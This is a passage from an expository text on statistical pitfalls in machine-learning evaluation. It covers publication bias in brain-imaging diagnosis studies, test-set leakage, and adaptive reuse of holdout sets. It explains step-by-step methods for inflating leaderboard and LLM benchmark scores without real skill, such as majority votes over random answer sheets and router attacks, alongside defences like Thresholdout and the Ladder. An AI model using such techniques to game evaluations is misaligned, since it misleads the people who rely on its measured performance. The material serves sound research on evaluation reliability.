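The Alzheimer's result agrees with the estimate, although a result could easily fall within an interval 12 points wide. The study was also smaller than the table suggests. Its developers used the 85,721 scans to train a network to tell men's brains from women's, then adapted it to detect Alzheimer's using 6,857 scans from 1,078 people. The network scored between 91% and 95% on three further datasets, also within the interval. A different model was trained on 17,076 routine hospital scans. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial Intelligence Approach May Help Detect Alzheimer's Disease*,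 it reached 90.3% at one outside hospital but 81.0% at others, which is below the interval.

The schizophrenia study's accuracy is seven points above the estimate, just inside its interval. The autism study's is 12 points below the estimate and outside its interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism study's developers might still improve their classifier. They may be right, since one study doesn't establish the highest accuracy anyone could achieve. But the same could be said of any large study that fell short, so a low result could never count against the method. Sampling error is also a poor explanation. If the developers tested all 1,026 people, the standard error was about 1.4 points, and the lower end of the interval is five points above the study's accuracy.

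A more likely explanation is that the estimate of 87% is too high. It is based on 17 studies, only four of which had more than 200 participants. Those four reported 70%, 77%, 90% and 91%, so two high results strongly influenced the estimate. The other autism estimate, from studies collected by Vabalas and colleagues, is 72%, and its interval does contain 75%. Those studies used various kinds of data, so they are not a direct check, but the two autism intervals don't overlap.

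Averaging only the published studies with more than 200 participants is a much cruder method, but it does about as well as the model on these three comparisons. It gives 84% for Alzheimer's, 73% for schizophrenia and 82% for autism, each about seven points from the later result. The model's errors are three, seven and 12 points, which also average about seven. Three cases are too few to rank the methods, but they provide no evidence that the model's correction is more accurate than ignoring small studies.

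### One curve, one threshold and bell-shaped noise

The model assumes that all studies of a disorder follow a single learning curve, whatever their scanners, patients and algorithms. The ADHD studies contradict this, since the two largest, with 929 and 1,177 participants, reported accuracies of 54% and 90%. The model limits $c$ to 0.5, so the standard deviation at those sizes is at most 1.6 points, and no threshold can explain a 36-point gap. Saidi and colleagues discard roughly the lowest tenth of the studies as outliers, which may remove the 54% result but not the 90% one. Studies of the same disorder evidently differ in ways that don't shrink with sample size.

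The limit on $c$ is also too tight for small studies. It allows a standard deviation of at most five points with 100 participants, but Varoquaux's comparison of cross-validated scores with independent tests implies about six. Scores are noisier still when a team tests on only 30% of its participants. The fitting procedure also requires $\alpha$ to be negative. This is a sensible assumption about learning, but it forces the corrected curves to rise, so the rise can't be counted as a finding.

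Saidi and colleagues prove that the averages and variances can be recovered given enough scores at every sample size. The Alzheimer's studies have 25 different sample sizes, but 20 of them occur only once, so the variance at those sizes cannot be estimated from their single scores. The noise also cannot be exactly normally distributed, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a score that four of the 31 studies reported.

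The assumption of one threshold at each sample size is no better supported. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) extracted 306,888 values of AUC, the ranking score that Roth used, from the abstracts of medical papers. They found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below each of these numbers, which researchers often call the start of a better category.

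This pattern also suggests that some low scores are raised rather than left unpublished. Researchers may re-analyse the data until the score passes the next round number, for instance by trying other predictors or removing patients who lower the score. Unlike truncation, which leaves low-scoring studies unpublished, re-analysis moves their scores above the threshold, where they pile up. *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, had a similar excess, so White and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to authors. Journals may still contribute, because authors often analyse their data before they know which journal will take the paper.

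### More uniform patients

In the schizophrenia studies that Schnack and Kahn (2016) examined in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, accuracies of 90% or more occurred in small groups. Above 50 patients, the highest accuracy fell steadily, to below 70% with more than 150. Schnack and Kahn attribute this trend to small studies having more uniform patients, since large studies have to relax their entry criteria and recruit more widely. Within a single sample, by contrast, accuracy rises as researchers add people.

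Some evidence suggests that differences between groups of patients matter. *Detecting schizophrenia at the level of the individual* used data from five sites. Classifiers trained on four sites and tested on the fifth scored 50% to 68%, lower than classifiers trained and tested within one site. Differences between scanners could account for part of that drop.

If small studies report high accuracies because their patients are so similar, those accuracies are correct for the narrow groups recruited, and a correction for publication bias would wrongly lower them. In that case, if the similarity accounts entirely for the high accuracies, small studies should do well on average even when unpublished results are included, whereas if selective publication is responsible, there should be many unpublished small studies with poor scores.

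Nobody has examined the unpublished studies, but public competitions reveal every entrant's result. *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines* discusses an Alzheimer's disease competition in which entrants estimated their own accuracy before an independent test. All 29 estimates were too high, by almost 20 points on average. In another medical-imaging competition, 46 of 48 entrants overestimated their performance. Journals had not selected these estimates for publication, so publication bias cannot be the only cause of inflated scores. The entrants may have picked their best result or tuned too closely to their own data, and the competition's patients may have differed from those in the entrants' data.

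Pooling studies of different disorders can also exaggerate the trend. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* found a correlation of −0.32 between sample size and accuracy across all its studies, but 0.02 among the schizophrenia studies. If researchers have more data on the disorders that are harder to detect, accuracy will fall as sample size grows, even without bias.

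### Leakage and tuning in genomic studies

Careless handling of test data can produce the same trend, because leakage from the test set inflates measured accuracy most when there are few cases. Barnett, Onete and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Machine Learning Meta-regression*, examined 41 studies that used genetic data to predict who had a disorder, covering 77 models and 27 disorders. In 44% of the studies, researchers had used the test cases to help choose the genetic variants for the model. This leakage was associated with an AUC 0.16 to 0.18 higher, enough to make a weak predictor look clinically useful.

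Reported performance also rose with the number of hyperparameters that researchers said they had tuned, by 0.02 per hyperparameter before any adjustment. Barnett and colleagues counted the hyperparameters, not the values or runs tried. Some of the increase may be real improvement, since tuning is supposed to help. The interaction between tuning and sample size is more revealing. Models with more training data had higher AUCs when researchers had tuned nothing, as learning theory predicts, but lower AUCs when they had tuned six or seven hyperparameters.

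Real improvement from tuning could explain why extra data helped less, but hardly why it was associated with worse performance. Barnett and colleagues suspect unreported leakage, in which developers tune their models on test cases. Small test sets are the easiest to fit this way. The pattern remained after they accounted for the leakage they could detect. These are correlations across 41 varied studies, however, and the large, heavily tuned studies may have had something else in common. Training size on its own was not significantly related to performance, so the inverse trend isn't universal.

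Some leakage inflates reported accuracy in large and small studies alike. If a model meant to predict a diagnosis uses a blood test that doctors ordered after making the diagnosis, adding patients won't reduce the inflation. Such leakage cannot explain why reported accuracy falls as sample size grows, and Saidi and colleagues acknowledge that their correction doesn't cover it.

Selection and overfitting probably both contribute to the high accuracy of small brain-imaging studies, but how much each contributes cannot be determined from the published accuracies. In the model of Saidi and colleagues, both effects shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and only the spread of the scores helps to separate them.

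### Registration, null results and a minimum test size

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. In a registered report, a journal also accepts the study at that stage, so it cannot later reject the study for low accuracy. In principle this addresses both the non-publication of poor results and re-analysis. There is limited evidence that it works for prediction models, partly because few researchers do it. White and colleagues call the uptake of registered reports modest and note that protocols don't completely prevent later changes to the analysis. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a 2026 review of models for diagnosing appendicitis in children, found prospective registration nearly absent.

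Journals can also agree to publish null results, as *PLOS ONE* does. The excess of AUCs just above 0.8 in that journal suggests that such a policy does little if authors have already reworked or shelved their poor results. A competition that publishes every entry avoids the problem, at least among its entrants.

The case for a minimum test size is stronger, because it limits how inflated published scores can be without requiring anyone to behave differently. Suppose true accuracy is 70% and only the luckiest 5% of studies are published. Published scores would be about 13 points too high on average if each study tested 50 people, and about three points too high if each tested 1,000. In the experiment by Flint and colleagues, large test sets protected against extreme scores, but larger datasets alone did not. The minimum therefore has to apply to the test set, because a study that trains on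 900 people and tests on 100 is as exposed to selection as any other study that tests on 100.

A minimum size would not reduce leakage that is the same at every size, and many research groups could not meet it. In *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a 2026 review, most of the studies still had fewer than 100 participants. Research groups with so few participants would have to pool their patients for testing, which would also make the test population more varied.

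## How feedback from a test set inflates later scores

Suppose a developer tests a model on 500 items and gets 80.0%. After changing one setting, the developer gets 80.6%, so they keep the change and build the next version on it. The gain is three more correct answers, which could easily be luck. If it was, the next version will probably keep most of that lucky gain, and the developer can add a little more by choosing later changes with the same test.

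Adaptive reuse means testing a model on the same items again after earlier scores on them have influenced its design. When someone picks the best of several finished models, luck affects the choice only once, but with adaptive reuse, the luck from many small choices can add up in a single model. This can happen even if the developer never sees a test item. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that changing a model even once because of a holdout score makes the model depend on the holdout data. The same applies to a company that checks every change to a product against one internal benchmark.

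### Where the usual guarantee breaks

The proof that a test score is unbiased takes a fixed model and replaces its expected score on each item with $R(f)$. A developer who reacts to feedback instead submits, in round $t$, the model

$$f_t=g(f_1,\hat{R}_1,\ldots,f_{t-1},\hat{R}_{t-1})$$

where $g$ stands for whatever the developer does with the results so far. The earlier scores depend on the test items, so $f_t$ depends on them too. Its expected score on those items need not equal its true performance, and Hoeffding's inequality, which also assumes a fixed model, no longer applies to it.

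For $k$ models fixed in advance, there is a simple guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, each score misses the truth by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. The probability that at least one of them does so is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound:

$$P\left(\text{some score is off by }\varepsilon\text{ or more}\right)\leq 2k\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

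Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 items, $\varepsilon$ is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. The error is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, so it grows slowly with the number of fixed models tested.

With feedback, the sum has to cover every model that the developer might have ended up with. Suppose the first $k$ models are fixed, and the developer builds one more model using only the knowledge of which of them scored above 50%. There are $2^k$ possible patterns of results, and each may lead to a different final model. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ in the bound gives

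$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln 40}{2n}}$$

which grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 10,000 items and 1,000 earlier models, it is 18.7 points instead of 2.3. A looser bound doesn't prove that scores really go this far wrong, but there is a simple construction that shows they can.

### A 60% score from coin flips

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how to climb a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Take a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are themselves coin flips, so that nobody can be more than 50% accurate on new questions. The following steps are from a version with code in Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*:

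1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets at random.
2. Submit each one and note its score.
3. If a sheet scored above 50%, keep it. Otherwise, flip every answer on it, which turns a score of 49.4%, for example, into 50.6%.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the 1,000 sheets now give.
5. Submit these majority answers.

The standard error of a random sheet's score is 0.5 points. A quantity that follows a bell curve lies 0.8 standard errors from its centre on average, so after step 3 the sheets average 50.4%. On any one question, about 504 of the 1,000 sheets are therefore right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is right whenever more than 500 are, and the probability of that is

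$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)\approx\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

with $\Phi$ as before. For $k=1{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, it is 60%. The approximation on the right holds while $k$ is much smaller than $n$, and it has the same $\sqrt{k/n}$ as the bound.

The submitter could also just quote the best of the random sheets, which would be an ordinary winner's curse. The expected scores on 10,000 items are as follows:

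| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The vote combines a little luck from every submission, whereas reporting the best submission uses the luck of only that one. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score this way.

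(The original version by Blum and Hardt discards the sheets that score below 50% instead of flipping them. With half as many votes, the final score is about 57%.)

Blum and Hardt ran their version on a simulated competition that imitated the rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Of the 12,000 items, 4,000 determined the public score. The final submission's public score was strongly inflated, while its score on the other 8,000 items stayed close to 50%. The submitter didn't need to know which items counted toward the public score. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places didn't prevent the inflation, because the method works as long as the rounding error is below about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

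### Careful work with the same result

The method also works with real models instead of coin flips. *The Leaderboard Problem*, a notebook of code and commentary, applies it to a simulated version of a Kaggle competition about hospital stays. It starts from two reasonable solutions and creates mixtures by taking each prediction at random from one or the other. It then keeps the mixtures that score better than the average of the two solutions and combines them by majority vote. Any two solutions work if they are different enough. To aim for first place, the notebook chains five rounds of 500 submissions each.

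An analyst can also inflate a score without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst building a classifier from 10,000 candidate variables, with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases. All the variables were random and unrelated to the labels. The analyst computed each variable's correlation with the label on the training data and again on the holdout data, and kept the variable only if the two correlations had the same sign and both were at least one standard error from zero. Of the variables kept, the final classifier added up the 500 with the strongest training correlations, reversing the sign of those with a negative correlation.

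This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The check on the holdout data, which looks like good practice, inflated the score because about 5% of useless variables (500 out of 10,000) pass it by chance. Those that pass have holdout correlations of about 1.5 standard errors on average, in the direction that raises the classifier's holdout score. By the same bell-curve calculation as for the random sheets, adding up 500 of them gives a holdout accuracy of 63%.

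The same data were used both to pick the variables and to score the classifier, as happens when features are chosen before cross-validation. According to Dwork and colleagues, the only known safe option used to be a fresh holdout set after every decision that depends on earlier results, which is expensive. The alternative is to keep one holdout set and limit what analysts can learn from its scores.

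### Why noise helps

The union bound suggests why a limit might work. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 pass-or-fail checks on a holdout set of 10,000 items, and access ends after the fifth failure. The results can then form only about eight trillion patterns, instead of $2^{1000}$. The bound for a final model based on those results is 4.1 points, compared with 18.7 for unrestricted pass-or-fail results. Dwork and colleagues call this scheme SparseValidate.

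Another approach is to add noise so that no single item has much influence on the answers. The formal version is differential privacy, a concept originally developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two test sets that differ in one item. A procedure is $\lambda$-differentially private if, for every possible output,

$$P(\text{output}\mid S)\leq e^{\lambda}\,P(\text{output}\mid S')$$

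This limits overoptimism, for the following reason. Suppose a developer chooses a model $f$ using only private answers. If we swap one test item for a fresh one, the probability of choosing any particular model changes by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda}$. The original item is now fresh data for whichever model the developer chooses, so the expected score on it is the model's true performance. Since this holds for every item,

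$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{R}(f)\right]\leq e^{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(f)\right]$$

With $\lambda=0.02$, models with a true accuracy of 80% would score at most 81.6% on average. This limit holds however the developer uses the answers, because further processing can't make a private answer less private. Each additional answer weakens the protection, but the total $\lambda$ grows roughly as the square root of the number of answers when each one reveals little.

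In a test set of $n$ items, a single item can change the average score by at most $1/n$, so a little noise can hide its effect. According to Hardt, the best methods known for adding such noise can answer $k$ adaptively chosen questions with an error of order $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With exact scores, the error can reach order $k^{1/2}/\sqrt{n}$. The noisy answers therefore remain useful until $k$ approaches $n^2$, whereas exact scores can become useless when $k$ approaches $n$.

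In 2014, Hardt and Ullman, and separately Steinke and Ullman, proved limits on how many adaptively chosen questions a method can answer accurately in a reasonable time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no such method can answer more than about $n^2$ questions if the questioner is trying to defeat it. Methods with unlimited computing time can answer exponentially many. The limit also applies only to methods that must answer every question accurately, so it does not rule out methods that answer fewer.

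### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, also by Dwork and colleagues, adds noise but saves most of it for the cases that need it. The developer can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. A query is any quantity between 0 and 1 that the developer wants to average, such as whether a model gets a case right. The algorithm has a threshold $T$, for example four percentage points, and a budget $B$:

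1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. Add random noise to the threshold and compare it with the gap between the two averages.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the training average.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average plus noise, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The developer already knows the training average, so step 3 reveals almost nothing about the holdout set except that the two averages roughly agree. Only step 4 reveals more than this, and the budget limits how often step 4 can occur.

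For $m$ queries in total, an error of at most $\tau$ and a failure probability of at most $\beta$, the number of holdout items has to be of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

The first factor is the holdout size needed to answer $m$ queries fixed in advance. Because $m$ appears only inside logarithms, the total number of queries can grow exponentially with $n$. The budget appears under a square root, so it can grow almost as fast as $n^2$. Hardt wrote in a 2015 article that the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout size. In the theorem, that limit applies only to queries that overfit, meaning those whose average on the training set is far from the true value.

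Dwork and colleagues repeated the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, this time using Thresholdout to answer queries about the holdout set, and the resulting classifier showed essentially no overfitting to that set. When they gave 20 of the variables a weak connection with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier, so the noise had not hidden the real signal. But the threshold makes the answers less precise. With $T$ at four points, a reported accuracy could be off by up to four points even if nothing had gone wrong.

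The guarantee requires far more data than ordinary test sets contain. To get 1,000 answers that are all within ten points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, a developer would need about 17 million holdout items by the theorem's constants. The experiment used 10,000 items with much less noise than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Anyone who runs Thresholdout on a typical test set is therefore relying on simulations like theirs.

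### The Ladder

A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Blum and Hardt built the Ladder on this observation. It has one setting, a margin $\eta$. If $B_{t-1}$ is the best score it has reported so far, its response to the next submission is

$$B_t=\begin{cases}\hat{R}(f_t)\text{ rounded to a multiple of }\eta & \text{if }\hat{R}(f_t)>B_{t-1}+\eta\\ B_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

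If the margin is one point and the best score so far is 80%, submissions that score 60% and 80.7% both get the reply "80%". A submission that scores 81.4% gets "81%".

The proof counts the possible histories. The best score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times before it reaches 100%. A complete history therefore consists of a short list of the rounds in which the score rose and the values it rose to. For $k$ submissions there are at most $(4k/\eta)^{1/\eta+2}$ such histories, and each leads to one particular next model. The union bound over all of them gives an error of about

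$$\eta+\sqrt{\frac{(1/\eta+2)\ln(4k/\eta)}{2n}}$$

A wider margin allows fewer feedback histories but hides more improvements. The best compromise is a margin of order $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which gives an error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ in the best score.

This is consistent with the hardness results, which apply to methods that must answer every question accurately. The Ladder gives most submissions no new information, so it can handle far more than $n^2$ of them.

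For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the best this formula can guarantee is an error of at most about 16 points at 95% confidence. This guarantee is weak, since the majority vote inflates scores on an ordinary leaderboard of that size by only ten points. The advantage appears when the number of submissions is very large. With a million, the limit rises only to about 19 points, while the majority vote would score almost 100% on an ordinary leaderboard.

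The Ladder does much better against the majority vote than it is guaranteed to. Among 1,000 random answer sheets, only about seven set a new record, so the submitter learns almost nothing about the rest. In the simulated competition with 4,000 scored items, Blum and Hardt adapted the vote to use only the sheets that had set a record. The final score's error was still no larger than expected from the best of the random sheets.

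For that experiment, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the margin automatically. It reports a new score if the submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. For two models that disagree on 10% of 10,000 items, this margin is about 0.3 points. They describe this significance test as mainly heuristic, since the submissions may already depend on the test items.

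They also reran a Kaggle competition about photo quality, which had 1,785 submissions from 200 teams and public scores computed on 3,600 items. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, and only the sixth and eighth places changed in the top ten of the final ranking. The rerun shows that the Ladder would have done little harm, but it can't show that the Ladder would have helped, because the competition had hardly any overfitting to prevent. The teams had also responded to Kaggle's scores and might have worked differently if they had seen the Ladder's.

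### Getting around the Ladder

The Ladder's protection depends on record scores being rare, but a submitter can make them common. Hardt considers a test where some items are so easy that the submitter already knows the answers. The submitter can start by getting many of these wrong on purpose, then correct a few more with each submission while answering the other items at random. Every submission then sets a record, so the Ladder reports its score. The submitter can subtract the known contribution of the easy items to learn how well the random answers did on the rest.

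Using this idea, Hardt proved that if a leaderboard's reported scores stay close to the observed ones, its error can't shrink faster than about $n^{-1/3}$. His Shaky Ladder adds noise to both the comparison and the reported score, and its error shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.4}$. Halving the error then takes 5.7 times as many items, compared with eight times as many at the $n^{-1/3}$ rate. It takes four times as many for models fixed in advance, which is the best any leaderboard can do. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ mostly neutralised the majority vote. On a 10,000-item test, that standard deviation is three percentage points, which is larger than many of the improvements people hope to detect.

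One person can also open several accounts and collect separate feedback on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the algorithm for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, so that the method doesn't rely on each team keeping to one account.

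Even if everyone is honest, the Ladder withholds information that developers want. A team whose model falls just short of the record cannot tell that it came close, and a real improvement smaller than the margin goes unreported. This may be one reason to prefer Kaggle's simpler approach, which Blum and Hardt describe. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and ranks them at the end on separate items whose scores they have not seen. Feedback then cannot distort the final ranking, though it can still inflate the public scores during the competition.

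Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout had been used in a live competition when their inventors published them. Blum and Hardt suggested such a trial, and Dwork and colleagues called for more work on when to apply the theory. Blum and Hardt also argued that the Ladder may describe what careful researchers already do, which would help explain why reuse is sometimes harmless. Researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

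### When many models can be the best

The Ladder assumes one ranking, but benchmarks for language models often cover several tasks, and users care about them to different degrees. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) asked what happens to the Ladder's protection when users can weight the criteria as they like.

Suppose three models are submitted in turn. The first has an accuracy of 90% on mathematics and 10% on law, the second 60% on both, and the third 10% on mathematics and 90% on law. The second model is the best so far for someone who weights the subjects equally, and the third is the best for someone who cares only about law. A leaderboard that reports the best score for every weighting would have to update after all three submissions. Each new record on a single criterion leaves less room for improvement before 100%, but with several criteria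 a model can set a record for one group of users while being mediocre for the rest.

Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of models that can successively take the lead by a fixed margin grows exponentially with the number of criteria. About $\log k$ criteria are therefore enough for all $k$ submissions to set a record under some weighting. A submitter can then learn the answer to any question by encoding the question in a model that is sure to win under the requested weighting, because the model's published score will be slightly higher or lower depending on the answer. This makes the leaderboard at least as hard to protect as a system that answers every question.

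The consequences are easiest to compare by asking how many items a test needs for a fixed level of accuracy and confidence:

| What developers learn while they work | Growth in the number of items needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all $k$ models are fixed | $\log k$ |
| The exact score of every model | at least $k$ |
| A suitably noisy score for every model | $\sqrt{k}$ |
| Clear improvements in a single ranking | $\log k$ |
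| The best score under any weighting of a fixed number of criteria | $\log k$ |
| The same, with the number of criteria at least a constant times $\log k$ | $\sqrt{k}$ |

Ignoring constants, $\log k$ is about 14 for a million submissions, while $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000. Publishing only the winner's name instead of the scores doesn't remove the $\sqrt{k}$ dependence, because a submitter can narrow down a model's score by repeatedly entering it against models whose scores are known and seeing which wins.

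Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder releases a model's scores, with noise, only if the model is clearly better than all earlier ones under at least one permitted weighting. For a fixed number of criteria, this gives the $\log k$ growth in the table. When there are many criteria, adding noise to the best score under the requested weighting works better and gives the $\sqrt{k}$ growth. Restricting users to comparing models on one criterion at a time also helps, because the $\sqrt{k}$ growth then returns only when the number of criteria is about as large as $k$.

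The theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of $\log k$, so we can't use it to tell whether a benchmark with five or ten tasks is at risk. In a simulation by Allouah and Duchi with 4,096 submissions and 2,000 items, 36 criteria were enough to reveal the score of every random predictor.

### Tests on four language-model benchmarks

To see whether fewer criteria can cause problems, Allouah and Duchi used published results from four collections of language-model tests. They built routers, programs that each divided the questions at random between two existing language models that were good at different questions. They didn't have to run the models because the answers and their scores were already recorded.

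In each of 250 trials, the researchers split the items at random into a reused set, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out set. They submitted 2,048 routers on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. The last submission was a majority vote over the routers that looked promising from the feedback, as in the construction with random answer sheets.

They compared two kinds of feedback that withhold most of what an ordinary leaderboard would show. Under the single-score rule, the submitter saw a router's average score only if it was a new record. Under the multi-task rule, the submitter saw a router's score on every task unless some earlier submission was at least as good on all the tasks and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that beat every genuine model on the reused items but not on the held-out items. The score gap is the largest difference during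 a trial between the best published average and the best average on the held-out items. The table gives its 90th percentile, which one trial in ten exceeded.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused items | Gap, multi-task | Gap, single score | False winners, multi-task | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
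| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial, so every win on the reused items was false. On HELM Lite, the final router under multi-task feedback had an average rank of 1.02 on the reused items and 4.06 on the held-out ones. The rules' results differed because of the amount of feedback each gave. On HELM Lite, the multi-task rule revealed the scores of about 13,000 random routers per trial, while the single-score rule revealed almost none.

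Part of each gap is ordinary sampling error. LiveBench had only 204 reused and 408 held-out items. Even without feedback, the binomial formula implies that a fixed model with 60% accuracy would score about seven points or more apart on two sets of these sizes in one trial out of ten. Chance alone could therefore produce a gap about as large as LiveBench's single-score gap of 7.2 points. The difference between the two rules is better evidence of the extra feedback's effect, and it ranges from 2.5 points on HELM Capabilities to 8.5 on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

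Requiring a clear improvement reduced the share of false winners. When a router on HELM Capabilities had to beat all earlier submissions by more than half a point under some weighting, that share fell from 93% to 67% with multi-task feedback. With the same margin, it fell from 56% to 8% with single-score feedback. Larger margins reduced it further, but eventually they also withheld genuine improvements, and the published best scores became less accurate.

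In these deliberate attacks, the researchers chose pairs of models whose mistakes complemented each other and submitted thousands of random combinations solely to exploit the feedback. Ordinary developers submit far fewer models and have other reasons for changing them. Allouah and Duchi therefore present the results as evidence of a vulnerability and leave open how often it affects normal development. They write that finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh items.

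## How much reuse has inflated scores in practice

Nobody develops models by taking a majority vote over random answer sheets, which can lift a useless classifier's score far above 50%. Measuring how ordinary development affects scores requires fresh items from the same population, on which the developers never had feedback. Kaggle competitions routinely provide such items, and researchers have collected new ones for two well-known image benchmarks.

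### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle splits a competition's test items, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores while they work, and their private scores decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. If feedback had inflated the public scores, the private scores would be lower.

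They found little sign of this. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, private scores rose almost exactly in step with public ones. One competition, on recognising spoken commands, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, a majority vote over as many random answer sheets would score about 99%. This is an extreme comparison, since no single team received all that feedback. But the top tenth of submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

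In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of entries scored lower on the private items than on the public ones, as expected. The gap was about one percentage point, at an accuracy of around 55%. With 59,657 public and 139,199 private items, that is about four standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing the top tenth by public score would account for at most 0.4 points of the gap.

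For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which no feedback could have influenced. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern. But the calculation treats each submission as if it had its own random split, and on tests with hundreds of thousands of items it detects gaps too small to matter. Among the best submissions, the possible effect of overfitting was typically under one point.

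Five of the accuracy competitions had clearly larger gaps. In one, on identifying floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers confirmed that the public and private items were not comparable samples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part of the test set had 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as outliers, partly because, in the competitions with small test sets, the gap shrank among the very best submissions, whereas overfitting should have widened it. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive reuse.

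### Rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had been testing models on the same images from both for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the old ones, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

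The drop has three possible components:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{old}}-\hat{R}_{\text{new}}=(\hat{R}_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})+(R_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{new}})+(R_{\text{new}}-\hat{R}_{\text{new}})$$

The first bracket is the inflation from reuse, together with ordinary luck on the old items. The second is the difference in difficulty between the old and new populations, and the third is sampling error on the new items. For 10,000 images, 95% of sampling errors are below one point, so the last bracket explains little. For a single model there is no way to tell the other two apart, but comparing many models helps:

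| Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model of the time | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet, the best of the time | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
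| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

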